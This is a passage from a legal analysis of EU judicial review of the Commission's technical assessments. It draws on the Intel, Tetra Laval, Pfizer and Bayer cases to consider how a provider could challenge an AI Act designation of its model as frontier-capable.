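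The EU courts at first deferred almost entirely to the executive's economic assessments. The 1951 treaty that set up the European Coal and Steel Community barred the Court from examining how the High Authority evaluated economic facts, except where it had misused its powers or manifestly disregarded the law. Kalintiri (2016) traces what followed in *What's in a Name?*. The Treaty of Rome dropped the restriction in 1957, but the Court of Justice brought back something similar in *Consten and Grundig* (56/64, 1966), which limited review of complex economic evaluations to the relevance of the facts and the legal consequences the Commission drew from them. In *Remia* (42/84, 1985), the Court said judges would check the procedure, the reasons given, the accuracy of the facts, and whether the Commission had made a manifest error or misused its powers. It did not settle how closely they would examine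 the Commission's reasoning from the facts to its conclusion.

### Tetra Laval and the evidence for a prediction

The Court of Justice dealt with that question in a case about drinks packaging. The Swiss-based company Tetra Laval was the world leader in cartons for liquid food, according to the legal news site LawFuel, and the French company Sidel was the world leader in machines that blow PET plastic bottles. The Commission prohibited their merger on 30 October 2001.

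The two companies sold different things, so the Commission mainly worried about what Tetra would do later. It expected drinks producers to move some products from cartons to PET, and it thought Tetra would use its power over carton customers to steer them towards Sidel's machines, for instance by tying sales or offering discounts. This is called leveraging. The harm would occur only if PET spread into products such as milk, Tetra found leveraging worthwhile, and Sidel's competitors failed to respond.

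The Court of First Instance (2002), now the General Court, annulled the prohibition. It was the third merger prohibition the court had struck down that year. According to Acquisition Finance Magazine's *The Burning Question*, the gaps in the Commission's decision included the likely reaction of competitors.

The Commission appealed, arguing that the lower court had demanded "convincing evidence" and replaced the Commission's view with its own. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005), the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal. It accepted that the Commission has a margin of discretion in economic matters, but held in paragraph 39 that judges must still review how the Commission interprets economic information. They must establish whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and can support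 the Commission's conclusions.

The last part of the test, whether the evidence can support the conclusion, narrows the Commission's margin of assessment most, because judges must follow the argument step by step, including the economics, to apply it. But if the evidence can support two conclusions, the Commission may still choose between them.

The Court of Justice also required particularly good evidence from the Commission when the chain of cause and effect is long and uncertain, as WilmerHale's *Antitrust and Competition Law Update* (2005) pointed out. This would help an AI provider only in some cases. Whether a model matches the leaders today is mostly a question about the present, which the Commission can test. But a finding that a model would match them once other companies had connected it to better tools would be a prediction with several uncertain steps, and the judges should require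 better evidence for it.

Tetra's success in court changed the result. After the 2002 judgment, the Commission reopened its examination and cleared the merger, subject to conditions, on 13 January 2003, less than three months later (European Commission, 2004). In *Control Data*, by contrast, the Commission had lost for lack of clear criteria and could refuse the customs exemption again with fuller reasons. It is harder for the Commission to restore a finding when the court has rejected the evidence for it than when the court has rejected only the explanation.

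The Court of First Instance applied the *Tetra Laval* test to technical assessments in *Microsoft v Commission* (T-201/04, 2007). The Commission had found, among other things, that Microsoft abused its dominant position by withholding information that competing server software needed to work properly with Windows. How much information competitors needed was a technical question. The court held that complex technical appraisals, like economic ones, receive only limited review in principle, but that the evidence behind them must meet the test. Microsoft lost on most points. In a dispute over an AI model, the Commission would cite the case to support its margin of discretion, and the provider would cite it to argue that the Commission's evidence must meet the *Tetra Laval* test.

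### CK Telecoms and the limits of the margin

In 2016 the Commission prohibited the owner of the British mobile network Three from buying its competitor O2. The deal would have reduced the United Kingdom's network operators from four to three, as Noerr's *European Court of Justice backs up European Commission’s tough approach* explained. The General Court reviewed the prohibition very thoroughly and annulled it in 2020, and the Commission appealed.

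Advocate General Kokott's Opinion in the appeal seemed to support a return to lighter review of the Commission's decisions. In Chillin'Competition's *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms*, the competition scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo described it as a major departure from *Tetra Laval* that would have limited the review of merger decisions to manifest errors. The law firm BCLP's note *Another SIEC in the wall* read the Opinion in much the same way. *Putting Limits on Judicial Creativity* argued instead that Kokott was restating existing law and discussing only the legal test for prohibiting a merger, which the courts had already classed as a complex economic assessment.

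In *Commission v CK Telecoms* (C-376/20 P, 2023), the Court of Justice kept the *Tetra Laval* test rather than adopting the proposal as most commentators understood it, and clarified where the Commission's margin of discretion applies. Under paragraph 124, the Commission has that margin "with regard to economic matters" when it applies the substantive rules of the Merger Regulation. Ibáñez Colomo took this to mean that lighter review applies only when the Commission decides whether the facts fit a legal concept, and only where that decision requires economics. The courts decide what the concept means, even if applying it requires economics.

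The Commission still won the appeal, partly because the Court of Justice interpreted the law for itself. The General Court had required the Commission to show that the merging firms were "particularly close" competitors, but the Court of Justice held that it was enough for them to be close. It also took a broader view of what makes a firm an important competitive force, a term that covers firms with more influence on competition than their market shares suggest. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court must rule once more*, 2023).

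An AI provider could likewise persuade the General Court that a model "matches" the most advanced models only if it equals them in every important field, then lose on appeal because the AI Act contains no such condition. Judges who decide questions of law for themselves may adopt a reading that favours the Commission.

The Court also settled how sure the Commission must be before it prohibits or clears a merger. The General Court had required a "strong probability" of harm. According to Ibáñez Colomo, the Court of Justice required only that the harm, or its absence, be more likely than not, and applied this standard to every kind of merger. If the courts applied it to designations, the Commission would have to show that a model more likely than not has capabilities equivalent to those of the leading models. They might not apply it in full, because the AI Act makes the provider substantiate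 its arguments when it notifies a model and claims an exception.

*CK Telecoms* does not define "complex". Advocate General Emiliou offered a definition in an Opinion in *ECB v Crédit lyonnais* (C-389/21 P), which a reader quoted in the comments on the Chillin'Competition post. On this view, a question is complex if reasonable, well-informed people could disagree about the answer, for example because the authority has to use a model or make assumptions. It is not enough that answering the question takes time, effort and specialist knowledge. An estimate of training compute from energy use would probably be complex under this definition, because it depends on assumptions about how efficiently the chips ran.

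### Intel: an economic test and its inputs

The judges examined the Commission's calculations most closely in *Intel*. Intel held around 70% or more of the market for x86 processors, the main chips in most personal computers, and AMD was its only significant competitor. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion after finding that it had given rebates to Dell, HP, NEC and Lenovo on condition that they bought all or nearly all of their processors from Intel, and had paid a retailer to sell only Intel-based computers. The Commission also found that Intel had paid three computer makers to delay, cancel or restrict products with AMD chips.

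In Intel, the Commission argued that loyalty rebates from a dominant firm were unlawful by nature, so it did not need to prove they could harm competition. It nevertheless devoted more than 500 paragraphs of its decision to an economic test of whether they could. The General Court upheld the decision in 2014 without examining Intel's criticisms of that test. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2017 (C-413/14 P). It held that loyalty rebates were only presumed unlawful, and that once Intel had produced evidence that its rebates could not restrict competition, the Commission had to analyse whether they could. Because the test had played an important role in the decision, the General Court should have considered all of Intel's arguments against it.

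The Commission used the as-efficient-competitor test to calculate whether a competitor with the same costs as Intel could have won some of a customer's business without selling at a loss. Dell, for example, was always going to buy many of its processors from Intel, so a competitor could compete only for the rest, known as the contestable share. If Dell bought that share elsewhere, it stood to lose its exclusivity rebate, and the competitor would have to compensate Dell through lower prices on a small number of chips.

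A simplified example shows how sensitive the test is to the number of chips a competitor can supply. Suppose a computer maker buys 100 chips at $100 each and gets $500 back if it buys only from Intel. A competitor that can supply 10 of those chips must compensate the computer maker for the whole $500, or $50 per chip, so it can charge at most $50. If each chip costs $60 to make, the competitor loses money, and the rebate is capable of shutting it out. If it can supply 20 chips, the compensation is $25 per chip, so it can charge $75 and make a profit. The competitor breaks even at 12.5 chips, which is the $500 rebate divided by the $40 difference between price and cost. In the Commission's terms, the required share is 12.5%, and the rebate fails the test if the contestable share, meaning the share the competitor can supply, is lower.

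#### Dell's figures

For Dell, the Commission set the contestable share at 7.1%, a figure from an internal Dell spreadsheet of January 2004 that modelled a gradual move to AMD. The required share exceeded 7.1% in nine of the 13 quarters the Commission examined, and the Commission concluded that the rebates could shut out a competitor from December 2002 to December 2005.

Intel replied that AMD could have competed for much more of Dell's business. A Dell executive wrote in a November 2005 email that, under the company's planning assumptions, Dell could move about 25% of its volume within six to twelve months. Intel's experts calculated from this a contestable share of 12.5% to 17.5% for the first year. An Intel manager also stated under oath that Dell would probably have bought 15% to 25% of its processors from AMD in the first year.

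In its 2022 judgment (T-286/09 RENV), the General Court gave the spreadsheet more weight than any one of Intel's documents because it was detailed and Dell had supplied it as a company. The court considered the Intel manager's statement weak on its own because the manager had an obvious interest in helping Intel. But it found that the statement, the email and other Dell evidence supported one another and together cast doubt on the 7.1% figure.

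The Commission's own figures weakened its case more. One estimate in its decision, based on what happened after Dell started buying from AMD in 2006, put the contestable share between 8.2% and 10.1%. In court, the Commission offered a new analysis of the executive's email that gave a range of 5.6% to 10.4%, and argued that this was consistent with 7.1%. The judges disagreed because the choice of figure affected the result. The required share was above 10.4% only in the last three quarters, so Intel would have passed the test in the other ten if the contestable share was 10.4%.

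The Commission replied that events in 2006 were weak evidence about earlier years. But elsewhere in the decision it had relied on the same events to rebut one of Intel's experts. The General Court did not let the Commission rely on them there and then discount them when they indicated a higher contestable share.

The Commission's analysis also had a problem that did not depend on Intel's evidence. In the first four quarters, from December 2002 to October 2003, the required share was never more than 6.6%. Intel therefore passed the test on the Commission's own figure of 7.1% for the contestable share, yet the Commission found that the rebates could exclude a competitor throughout the period. The Commission suggested that the contestable share might have been lower in the early quarters, but it had never calculated by how much. At the hearing, it explained that it had used 7.1% for the whole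 period for "technical reasons".

The Commission's fallback arguments did not fill the gap. Its second method of calculation covered only the period from Dell's 2005 tax year onwards. It also relied on "reinforcing factors", such as the possibility that Intel would give Dell's lost rebates to Dell's competitors, but it had not worked out how much difference these factors made, so the judges could not check them.

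#### The missing months at HP

The Commission's error over HP was simpler. It found that, from November 2002 to May 2005, the rebates could exclude a competitor, but its main table started only in the last quarter of HP's 2003 tax year. The Commission pointed to another table, which it had presented as a check covering the whole of Intel's first agreement with HP. That table gave a total of 7,079,382 processors.

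The General Court added up the main table's figures for three quarters (2,416,750, 2,200,225 and 2,462,407). The total exactly matched the figure in the supposed check, which had reused those three quarters and left out the earlier months. The Commission argued that HP's rebates had been stable, but the required share also depended on prices and on how many chips HP bought, and the decision did not show that these had stayed the same.

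In court the Commission produced calculations for two of the missing quarters, but the judges refused to consider them. The judges review the reasoning in the decision, and they cannot uphold the decision on the basis of an analysis the Commission carried out afterwards. They had rejected its new calculations for Dell for the same reason.

#### What remained of the decision

The General Court annulled the findings on the rebates but not those on the payments to delay or restrict AMD products. It still annulled the whole fine because it could not tell how much related to each practice, as Slaughter and May's *General Court annuls European Commission’s 2009 €1.06 billion fine on Intel* explained. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal on 24 October 2024 (C-240/22 P). Intel has since challenged a further fine in the same matter, as the General Court noted in a later case.

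### Benchmarks as inputs

A comparison based on benchmarks has much in common with the test in *Intel*, because the Commission would compare one set of estimates with another and draw a yes-or-no conclusion. It would have to decide which models count as the leaders, which tests to use, how to run them and how close the scores must be to "match". Near the borderline, a modest change in one of these choices could reverse the result.

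The provider would start with the Commission's file, since the figures that most weakened the Commission's case in *Intel* came from its own work. If evaluators had run a programming test under two sets of instructions and the decision mentioned only the higher score, the provider could argue that the evidence was incomplete. It could make a similar point if the Commission accepted a public leaderboard's scores for the leading models but dismissed its score for the provider's model.

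A gap like the missing months at HP could also arise with AI models, because providers update them often, sometimes without changing the name. If the Commission had tested only the latest of three versions covered by a designation, it would need evidence that the earlier two performed similarly. The same issue would arise if it compared a model released in October with the leading models' reference scores from February, because those models might already have been overtaken.

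Supporting factors that the Commission had not quantified would also be vulnerable to challenge. For example, a decision might say that a model's ability to use software tools "reinforces" the conclusion from its test scores. Under *Intel*, the judges could ask how much the tools improved performance and whether the leading models had the same tools. If the Commission had not tested this before adopting its decision, it could not add the results during the court case.

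*Intel* helps a provider less on who gets the benefit of the doubt. The General Court applied the rule that any doubt must benefit the firm accused of an infringement, which follows from the presumption of innocence. Intel therefore only had to give the judges reason to doubt that the contestable share was 7.1%, without proving that it was 10% or 15%. A designation involves no accusation of infringement and no fine, so the Commission would argue that the rule does not apply.

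The difference can decide a case. Suppose a leading model answers 85% of a 200-question test correctly and the provider's model answers 80%. If the results are independent, the usual 95% margin of error on the five-point gap is about plus or minus 7.4 points, so the provider's model could be anywhere from slightly better than the leader to about 12 points worse. If doubt benefits the provider, this test cannot support a finding that the models match. If the provider has to show that the Commission's conclusion is implausible, as *AIUFFASS* requires, the same test hardly helps it, because equality is well within that range.

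Under *AIUFFASS*, the court would probably have upheld the Commission's 7.1% estimate of Dell's contestable share. The figure came from a detailed document of the right period, and an estimate of 8.2% or even 10.4% does not make it implausible. But Intel passed the test in four quarters, and the HP analysis left out some months, so the Commission's conclusions did not follow from its own calculations. That is an error under any standard of review. A provider contesting a designation should therefore look first for contradictions and gaps like these, and rely less on rival estimates.

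The rule on doubt could apply again if the Commission used a single decision to classify a model for the first time and fine its provider for breaching Article 55. The classification would then be part of the infringement, and the provider would have a strong argument that doubts about the classification should count in its favour. The provider would lose much of that advantage if an earlier designation had become final or the compute presumption applied.

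The Commission can also make a finding harder to overturn by explaining in its decision why the conclusion would hold even without a given benchmark. Annex XIII of the AI Act allows an overall assessment of several criteria, so the finding need not depend on a single figure, as the finding on Intel's rebates to Dell did. The provider would then have to show that the remaining evidence was too weak. The Commission would need to do more than say that no single test was decisive, because the reinforcing factors in *Intel* failed for lack of such an explanation.

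### What makes an error manifest

In practice, a "manifest" error need not be obvious, since the General Court needed more than 100 paragraphs to deal with Intel's rebates to Dell. Kalintiri argues that judges applying the test look for four defects: the Commission got the material facts wrong, left out a relevant factor, let an irrelevant factor distort the analysis, or failed to meet the standard of proof.

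In a finding about capabilities, a leak of the test questions would be a relevant factor that the Commission should consider. The number of people who use a model might be irrelevant if the Commission treated popularity as evidence of capability, although it could be relevant to a finding about the model's impact on the market. The General Court has also held, in a judgment that Kalintiri cites, that an error is not manifest if it could not have had a decisive effect on the outcome. A provider therefore has to show what would change if the Commission corrected the error.

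Kalintiri also observes that an assessment can become less complex over time. Market definition used to be a standard example of a complex economic assessment. After decades of judgments and guidance, the Commission now has fairly settled steps to follow, and the courts have sometimes checked closely whether it did so. AI evaluation has no comparable body of practice yet, which favours the Commission in the first cases. If the Commission publishes detailed methods for comparing models, its findings will be easier to defend, but judges will also be able to check whether it followed those methods.

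Ibáñez Colomo separates law, policy and expertise. The courts decide what the law means, while the Commission has wide discretion over policy, such as which companies to investigate first. The Commission's discretion over expert questions is limited, because it must work from the best available knowledge and cannot pick an unorthodox theory just because the result is convenient. In *Airtours* (T-342/99, 2002), for example, the Court of First Instance annulled a merger prohibition after comparing the Commission's idea of collective dominance with mainstream economic thinking about how firms coordinate without an agreement.

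On this account, a provider could argue that the Commission must respect whatever specialists agree on about testing AI models, such as the need to check for leaked questions. Where specialists disagree, Ibáñez Colomo draws a stricter lesson from *Budapest Bank* (C-228/18, 2020). The Court of Justice held that the Commission or a national authority can treat an agreement as anticompetitive without examining its effects only if there is sufficiently general and consistent experience of such agreements. The provider might argue that there is no such experience of what benchmarks measure. This seems to read too much into *Budapest Bank*, which limited when an authority can skip examining effects, while the AI Act requires the Commission to assess capabilities and expressly mentions benchmarks. If disagreement among experts were enough to prevent a finding, the Commission could hardly ever apply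 the Act to a borderline model.

The three categories also overlap in practice. *«Il n’y a pas de lois, il n’y a que des circonstances»* points out that interpreting a legal concept can be inseparable from the economic tools used to apply it, so two standards of review can apply to the same issue. The phrase "the most advanced general-purpose AI models" raises this problem. How many models it covers is a question of law, but a sensible answer requires technical judgment about how far apart the leading models are.

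### Fair trial and full review

Companies fined by the Commission have long argued that allowing it any margin of discretion is incompatible with the right to a fair trial, because the Commission both investigates and decides cases. In *Menarini Diagnostics v Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights considered a €6 million fine that the Italian competition authority had imposed for price-fixing in diabetes tests. The court treated the fine as criminal under the European Convention on Human Rights. It held that an administrative authority could impose such a fine only if the company could then go to a court with the power to examine all the relevant questions of fact and law. The majority found that the Italian courts had examined those questions.

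The Court of Justice responded within three months, in *KME* (C-272/09 P and C-389/10 P) and *Chalkor* (C-386/10 P), which arose from cartels in copper tubes. It held that judges may not rely on the Commission's margin of discretion to avoid reviewing the law and the facts in depth. On that basis, it considered the EU system compatible with the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter. The companies still lost because the General Court had examined their arguments closely, even though it had referred to the Commission's discretion.

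Critics can fairly say that if judges always carry out an in-depth review, it is not obvious what the Commission's margin of discretion leaves it to decide, and that if something does remain, the review is not complete. The reply is that courts are not regulators. *Understanding Limits of Judicial Review in CL* (2014) argues that an appraisal of the facts sometimes has no right or wrong answer, and that where there is room for choice, the Commission should make it. The choice between two respectable tests of mathematical ability is an example. Whether the questions in one of them had leaked into the training data is a matter of fact, which judges can examine in depth without taking over the regulator's job.

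That seems the better way to reconcile the cases, and it also fits *Tetra Laval*. A provider would get review that is not literally full, but is closer than the phrase "manifest error" suggests.

The fair-trial argument is weaker for a designation than for a fine, since *Menarini*, *KME* and *Chalkor* all concerned fines for cartels. The provider still has its rights under Article 47, but the European Court of Human Rights has allowed courts some deference to specialised regulators. In *Sigma Radio Television v Cyprus* (2011), a broadcasting case, it accepted review by a court that could annul the regulator's decisions for errors of fact or law but could not replace them with its own.

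The Court of Justice held in *Chalkor* that, even in an in-depth review, judges do not search a decision for errors on their own initiative, apart from a few points of public policy. The company has to raise its objections and produce evidence for them. If a provider does not challenge how the Commission ran a benchmark, the General Court will probably not examine the score.

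## Pfizer and Bayer: decisions taken under scientific uncertainty

Doubts about the Commission's figures helped the company in *Intel*, but scientific uncertainty can help the regulator in public health and environmental cases. This is because the precautionary principle lets EU authorities act against a risk before scientists have established that it is real or how serious it is. If the principle applied to frontier-capability findings, the Commission could designate a model on weaker evidence than it needs to block a merger. The two leading cases are *Pfizer*, on an antibiotic in animal feed, and *Bayer*, on pesticides that endanger bees.

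### The ban on virginiamycin

For many years farmers put small doses of antibiotics in animal feed to make the animals gain weight faster and on less food. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. It belongs to the streptogramins, a class that doctors also use against human infections. Some scientists feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to the whole class and pass the resistance on to people.

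Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed based on a report by its veterinary laboratory. Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle* that the laboratory conceded there was no acute threat, since Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, but warned that this could change. The Commission consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, which answered in July 1998 that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. The committee added that nobody could make a full risk assessment without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to humans.

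A week later Denmark submitted a new study on live rats, which offered further evidence that resistance could spread from animals to people. The committee replied only that the study contained nothing new. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, still banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives in December 1998. It described the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research.

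Pfizer sued, arguing that the EU institutions had pursued "zero risk" for political reasons and ignored the science. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99, 2002), the Court of First Instance upheld the ban.

### The minimum evidence for a precautionary measure

The court divided such a decision into a scientific part and a political part. According to its press release, included in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), experts must first assess the risk as thoroughly as the urgency of the matter allows. The public authority then decides how much risk society should accept and what to do about it.

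The authority does not have to prove that the harm will occur or how severe it would be. But it cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk, which the court described as "mere conjecture" that nobody has scientifically verified. The data available when it acts must adequately support some probability of harm. The court also rejected zero risk as a standard, since no one can prove that a feed additive will never cause harm.

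The Council met this minimum with three scientific studies linking antibiotics in feed to resistance in humans. None was conclusive, but the court held that the Council did not have to wait for better ones. Pfizer also argued that Danish doctors had treated the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics were being developed and that resistant bacteria endangered only patients with weak immune systems. The court answered that resistance is virtually irreversible, that the Council could try to keep as many antibiotics effective as possible, and that patients with weak immune systems deserve particular protection. These answers mostly concern how much risk is acceptable, a question on which the institutions had broad discretion.

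### Departing from the experts

The court held that the scientific committee's opinion did not bind the Council, because the committee's members had scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate or political responsibility. However, an institution that departs from the committee's opinion must explain why, and the scientific quality of its explanation must be "at least commensurate" with that of the opinion.

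The Council satisfied this condition largely by using the committee's own work. Segnana notes that the Council relied mainly on points the committee had analysed but drew a different conclusion from them. The two bodies had also considered somewhat different questions, since the committee had looked for an immediate risk in Denmark, while the Council was concerned with long-term effects across the Community.

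The institutions' reliance on the rat study was harder to defend. The committee's brief reply did not count as a scientific opinion, because the committee had not followed its own rules of procedure or given reasons. The institutions said that another body, the Standing Committee, had analysed the study. According to the Spanish text of the Court of First Instance's judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), that committee consisted of member states' representatives under a Commission chair, much like the customs group in the Munich microscope case. The court held that it was not an independent scientific body and that its analysis could not replace an expert opinion.

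The court held that only exceptional circumstances could excuse the gap, and found that they existed. The institutions already had the committee's earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's comments, so they knew enough to assess the study themselves. On the same day, in *Alpharma* (T-70/99), the court upheld the ban on another of the four antibiotics, bacitracin zinc, although the committee had given no opinion on that product. Reliable information about similar antibiotics was enough. The exception applied in both of the first two cases, which suggests that it is not very demanding, though in each case the institutions had substantial scientific material.

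### Bees and neonicotinoids

The Commission relied on the same principle when it restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides in 2013. Bayer made two of them, imidacloprid and clothianidin, and Syngenta made the third, thiamethoxam. Misuse of products containing them had killed honeybee colonies in 2008 and 2009. In March 2012, two studies in *Science* suggested that even ordinary doses could weaken colonies.

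The Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to examine the studies. EFSA found that the researchers had used higher concentrations than bees normally encounter in nectar, and it called for more research, according to the General Court's judgment in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018). The Commission also wanted a new risk assessment by the end of 2012. When EFSA warned that it might miss the deadline, the Commission kept the date and narrowed the task to treated seeds and granules. In January 2013 EFSA reported many gaps in the data and high acute risks to bees from several uses, including risks from dust that drifts when treated maize is sown. In May the Commission banned most uses on about 100 crops, the sale of most treated seed for those crops, and all non-professional use.

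Bayer lost before the General Court in 2018 and again before the Court of Justice in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021). The parties agreed that a later deadline would have allowed a better assessment, which might have ruled out some of the risks. The Court of Justice held that nobody can demand an exhaustive assessment where the precautionary principle applies, because the principle presupposes uncertainty. Bayer had a right to comment, and did so several times, but it had no right to make the Commission wait while Bayer ran new studies to fill the gaps.

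EFSA had also departed from the official guidance on testing pesticides for harm to bees after finding weaknesses in it. The Court of Justice accepted this because a review can draw on scientific or technical knowledge from any source.

#### What the Commission had to prove

A producer that wants approval for a pesticide must prove that the pesticide meets the safety criteria. The General Court held that when the Commission reviews an existing approval, it must show that the substance no longer meets those criteria. Solid and convincing evidence that raises reasonable doubt is enough, even if the science remains unsettled. The Court of Justice added that the burden then returns to the producer to prove that its substance is safe enough.

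This arrangement mattered a great deal because it allowed the Commission to restrict the products without establishing how many bees had to die before a colony was in danger. The legal criterion concerned the survival and development of bee colonies, while much of EFSA's evidence concerned individual bees. Everyone accepted that the two were connected, but no one knew how many deaths would endanger a colony.

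The General Court was stricter about extending the evidence to new uses. EFSA had not assessed spraying on leaves, so the Commission had to show that it could reasonably assume similar risks. The Court rejected the Commission's explanation that the chemical might move down through the plant from the leaves, because the studies on both sides were weak. But it accepted that spray could fall on the soil, enter the roots and spread upwards through the plant, which was enough to support the restriction.

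The judges also checked Bayer's figures. Bayer claimed that about 80% of people in a survey said they always or mostly read pesticide labels. The copy of the survey it gave the court put the figure at 66%, and the judges used the remaining 34% to support the ban on amateur use.

The Court of Justice held on appeal that the Commission may review an approval at any time, without new science, though restricting a product still requires solid evidence. Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021) reported a Bayer spokesperson's comment that the Commission now had "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence. The comment is fair about when a review can begin but overstates the Commission's freedom to restrict a product.

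### Uncertain harm and present capability

The Commission has a reasonable case for applying this approach to AI. The precautionary principle is a general principle of EU law that covers public health and safety, and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm to both. The science of evaluating models is young, and specialists disagree about what many benchmark scores mean. Designation is also milder than a ban. The Commission would argue that if the Council could ban an antibiotic on incomplete evidence, the Commission can require risk assessments and incident reports on similar evidence.

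The provider would answer that precaution concerns harm that may happen, while the test in Article 3(64) is whether a model matches the most advanced models now, which doesn't depend on whether it ever hurts anyone. The legislators already acted with caution when they imposed duties on frontier models without proof of harm and added the compute presumption. Relaxing the proof required for capability as well would count the same concern twice.

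The provider has the better argument on capability, partly because this kind of uncertainty is often quicker to reduce. Evaluators with proper access can often compare two models in days or weeks, whereas measuring how antibiotic resistance spreads from farms to hospitals can take years. If the Commission could have run an obvious test and did not, it would struggle to show that its assessment was as thorough as circumstances allowed.

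Testing cannot remove all doubt about a model's capabilities, because scores depend on the instructions and tools that evaluators use. The Commission can deal with this doubt without the precautionary principle, because it already has a margin of discretion for complex technical assessments. The General Court applied the *AIUFFASS* test of implausibility in *Bayer* too.

The precautionary principle would lower the standard of proof. Suppose the Commission's evaluators think there is a 40% chance that a model would match the leaders if it had good tools. That is too low to designate the model under *CK Telecoms*, which requires a finding to be more likely than not. It might be enough under *Bayer*, if solid evidence supported the estimate. But the burden of proof would not necessarily shift to the provider as it did in *Bayer*. The Court of Justice based that part of its reasoning on a provision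 that requires pesticide producers to demonstrate safety, and the AI Act has no equivalent for a model below the compute threshold.

Precaution fits better where the Act deals with consequences. Under Article 51(1)(b) the Commission may designate a model for its impact, and under Article 52(2) a provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risks. If a provider relied on safeguards meant to stop its model from helping to make biological weapons, and tests of them gave mixed results, the Commission could cite *Pfizer* and *Bayer* to justify rejecting the argument. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, however, providers are to base their arguments on capabilities. This weakens the Commission's position, because it has less room to invoke precaution the more it confines the debate to capability.

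The ruling on leaf spraying could matter for families of models. If the Commission tested a large model and then designated a smaller one trained on the large model's outputs, a shared brand name would not be enough to justify the designation. The Commission would need a specific reason to expect similar abilities, such as evidence that this kind of training preserves them.

### When the scientific panel and the Commission disagree

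Under the AI Act, the scientific panel advises on the classification of models and sends qualified alerts, but its views do not bind the Commission. Suppose the panel advises that a model is clearly behind the leaders and the Commission designates it anyway. Under *Pfizer* the Commission may do so if its decision responds to the panel's reasoning at a comparable scientific level, and merely citing the need for caution would not be enough. The decision could show that the panel tested the model without a code-execution tool that customers normally use, and that with the tool its scores rise to the leaders' level.

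The Commission would have less freedom than the Council had in *Pfizer*. The Council could accept much of its committee's science and still choose to tolerate less risk, because that choice was political. Whether one model matches another is a technical question, so a Commission that disagreed with the panel about capability would have to justify its view on technical grounds. The judges would check whether its evidence supports the conclusion, as *Tetra Laval* requires.

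The AI Office could also try to avoid a disagreement with the scientific panel by not consulting it. *Pfizer* weighs against this, since the court expected the institutions to consult the scientific committee even though the legislation did not require this, unless they had an equivalent scientific basis for their decision. In *Bayer*, however, the Court of Justice allowed the Commission itself to assess the risks of leaf spraying, because the law did not oblige it to consult EFSA. But the Commission was extending findings that EFSA had already made about the same chemicals. If no independent expert had examined a model, the AI Office would have to show that its own technical work was of the same quality as independent expert advice.

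In the opposite case, the panel sends an alert but the Commission declines to designate the model. A December 2025 judgment on the insecticide cypermethrin (C-316/24 P) suggests that the courts can be strict when an authority is less cautious than its experts. PAN Europe, the campaign group that won the case, describes it in *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (2026). EFSA had identified critical concerns, but the Commission renewed the approval on the basis of protective measures that EFSA had never validated. The General Court accepted this, but the Court of Justice overturned its judgment, partly because the General Court had not checked whether the measures were realistic.

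Few people could bring such a case about an AI model. PAN Europe sued under a procedure that lets environmental groups ask the Commission to review its own decisions under environmental law, and go to court if it refuses. The AI Act has no similar procedure, so the ordinary limits on standing would apply, and the courts might never review a decision to disregard the panel's alert.

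## Titanium dioxide: a scientific classification annulled for what it left out

The EU institutions won *Pfizer* and *Bayer* even though the science was incomplete, but the Commission lost a later case on titanium dioxide because the expert committee it relied on had left a known property of the powder out of one calculation. The General Court ruled in 2022 and the Court of Justice in 2025. The case is the best guide so far to how a provider might challenge the technical content of an evaluation without asking the judges to redo it.

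Titanium dioxide is a white pigment found in paints, plastics, cosmetics, medicines and toys. In May 2016 the French health and safety agency ANSES proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. A public consultation drew 514 comments, and industry unanimously opposed any classification. In September 2017 the Committee for Risk Assessment of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) agreed by consensus on a milder category, suspected carcinogen.

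The Commission followed the committee in a delegated regulation dated 4 October 2019 and published in February 2020. The classification applied to powders containing at least 1% of particles no more than 10 micrometres across. The General Court's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022) quotes a note that the Commission attached to the classification. According to the note, the hazard arises when people inhale so much dust that their lungs can no longer clear it properly.

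### The rats and the density of the dust

The most important evidence was a 1995 study by Heinrich and colleagues, which ECHA's *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of Titanium dioxide* (2017) describes. Female rats breathed air containing about 10 milligrams of titanium dioxide per cubic metre for 18 hours a day, five days a week, over two years. The particles were ultrafine, 15 to 40 nanometres across. Thirteen of 100 exposed rats developed malignant lung tumours called adenocarcinomas, compared with one of 217 unexposed rats. ANSES had given the study a low reliability score, partly because the researchers used only females and a single concentration that varied over time, but the committee considered it reliable enough.

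The committee had to address lung overload before it could rely on the tumours. Cells called alveolar macrophages swallow inhaled dust and help carry it out of the lungs. If they take in too much, they slow down and eventually stop moving. The dust then builds up, the lungs become chronically inflamed, and tumours can follow. Rats react this way to various poorly soluble dusts, so tumours in badly overloaded lungs may be weak evidence about titanium dioxide itself or about people.

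The committee estimated the overload using a method that Morrow had published in 1988 and 1992. Morrow proposed that clearance slows markedly once particles fill 6% of the macrophages' volume and almost stops at 60%. A rat's lungs contain about 25 million macrophages of about 1,000 cubic micrometres each, or about 25 cubic millimetres in total. Clearance would therefore almost stop once the macrophages held 15 cubic millimetres of dust.

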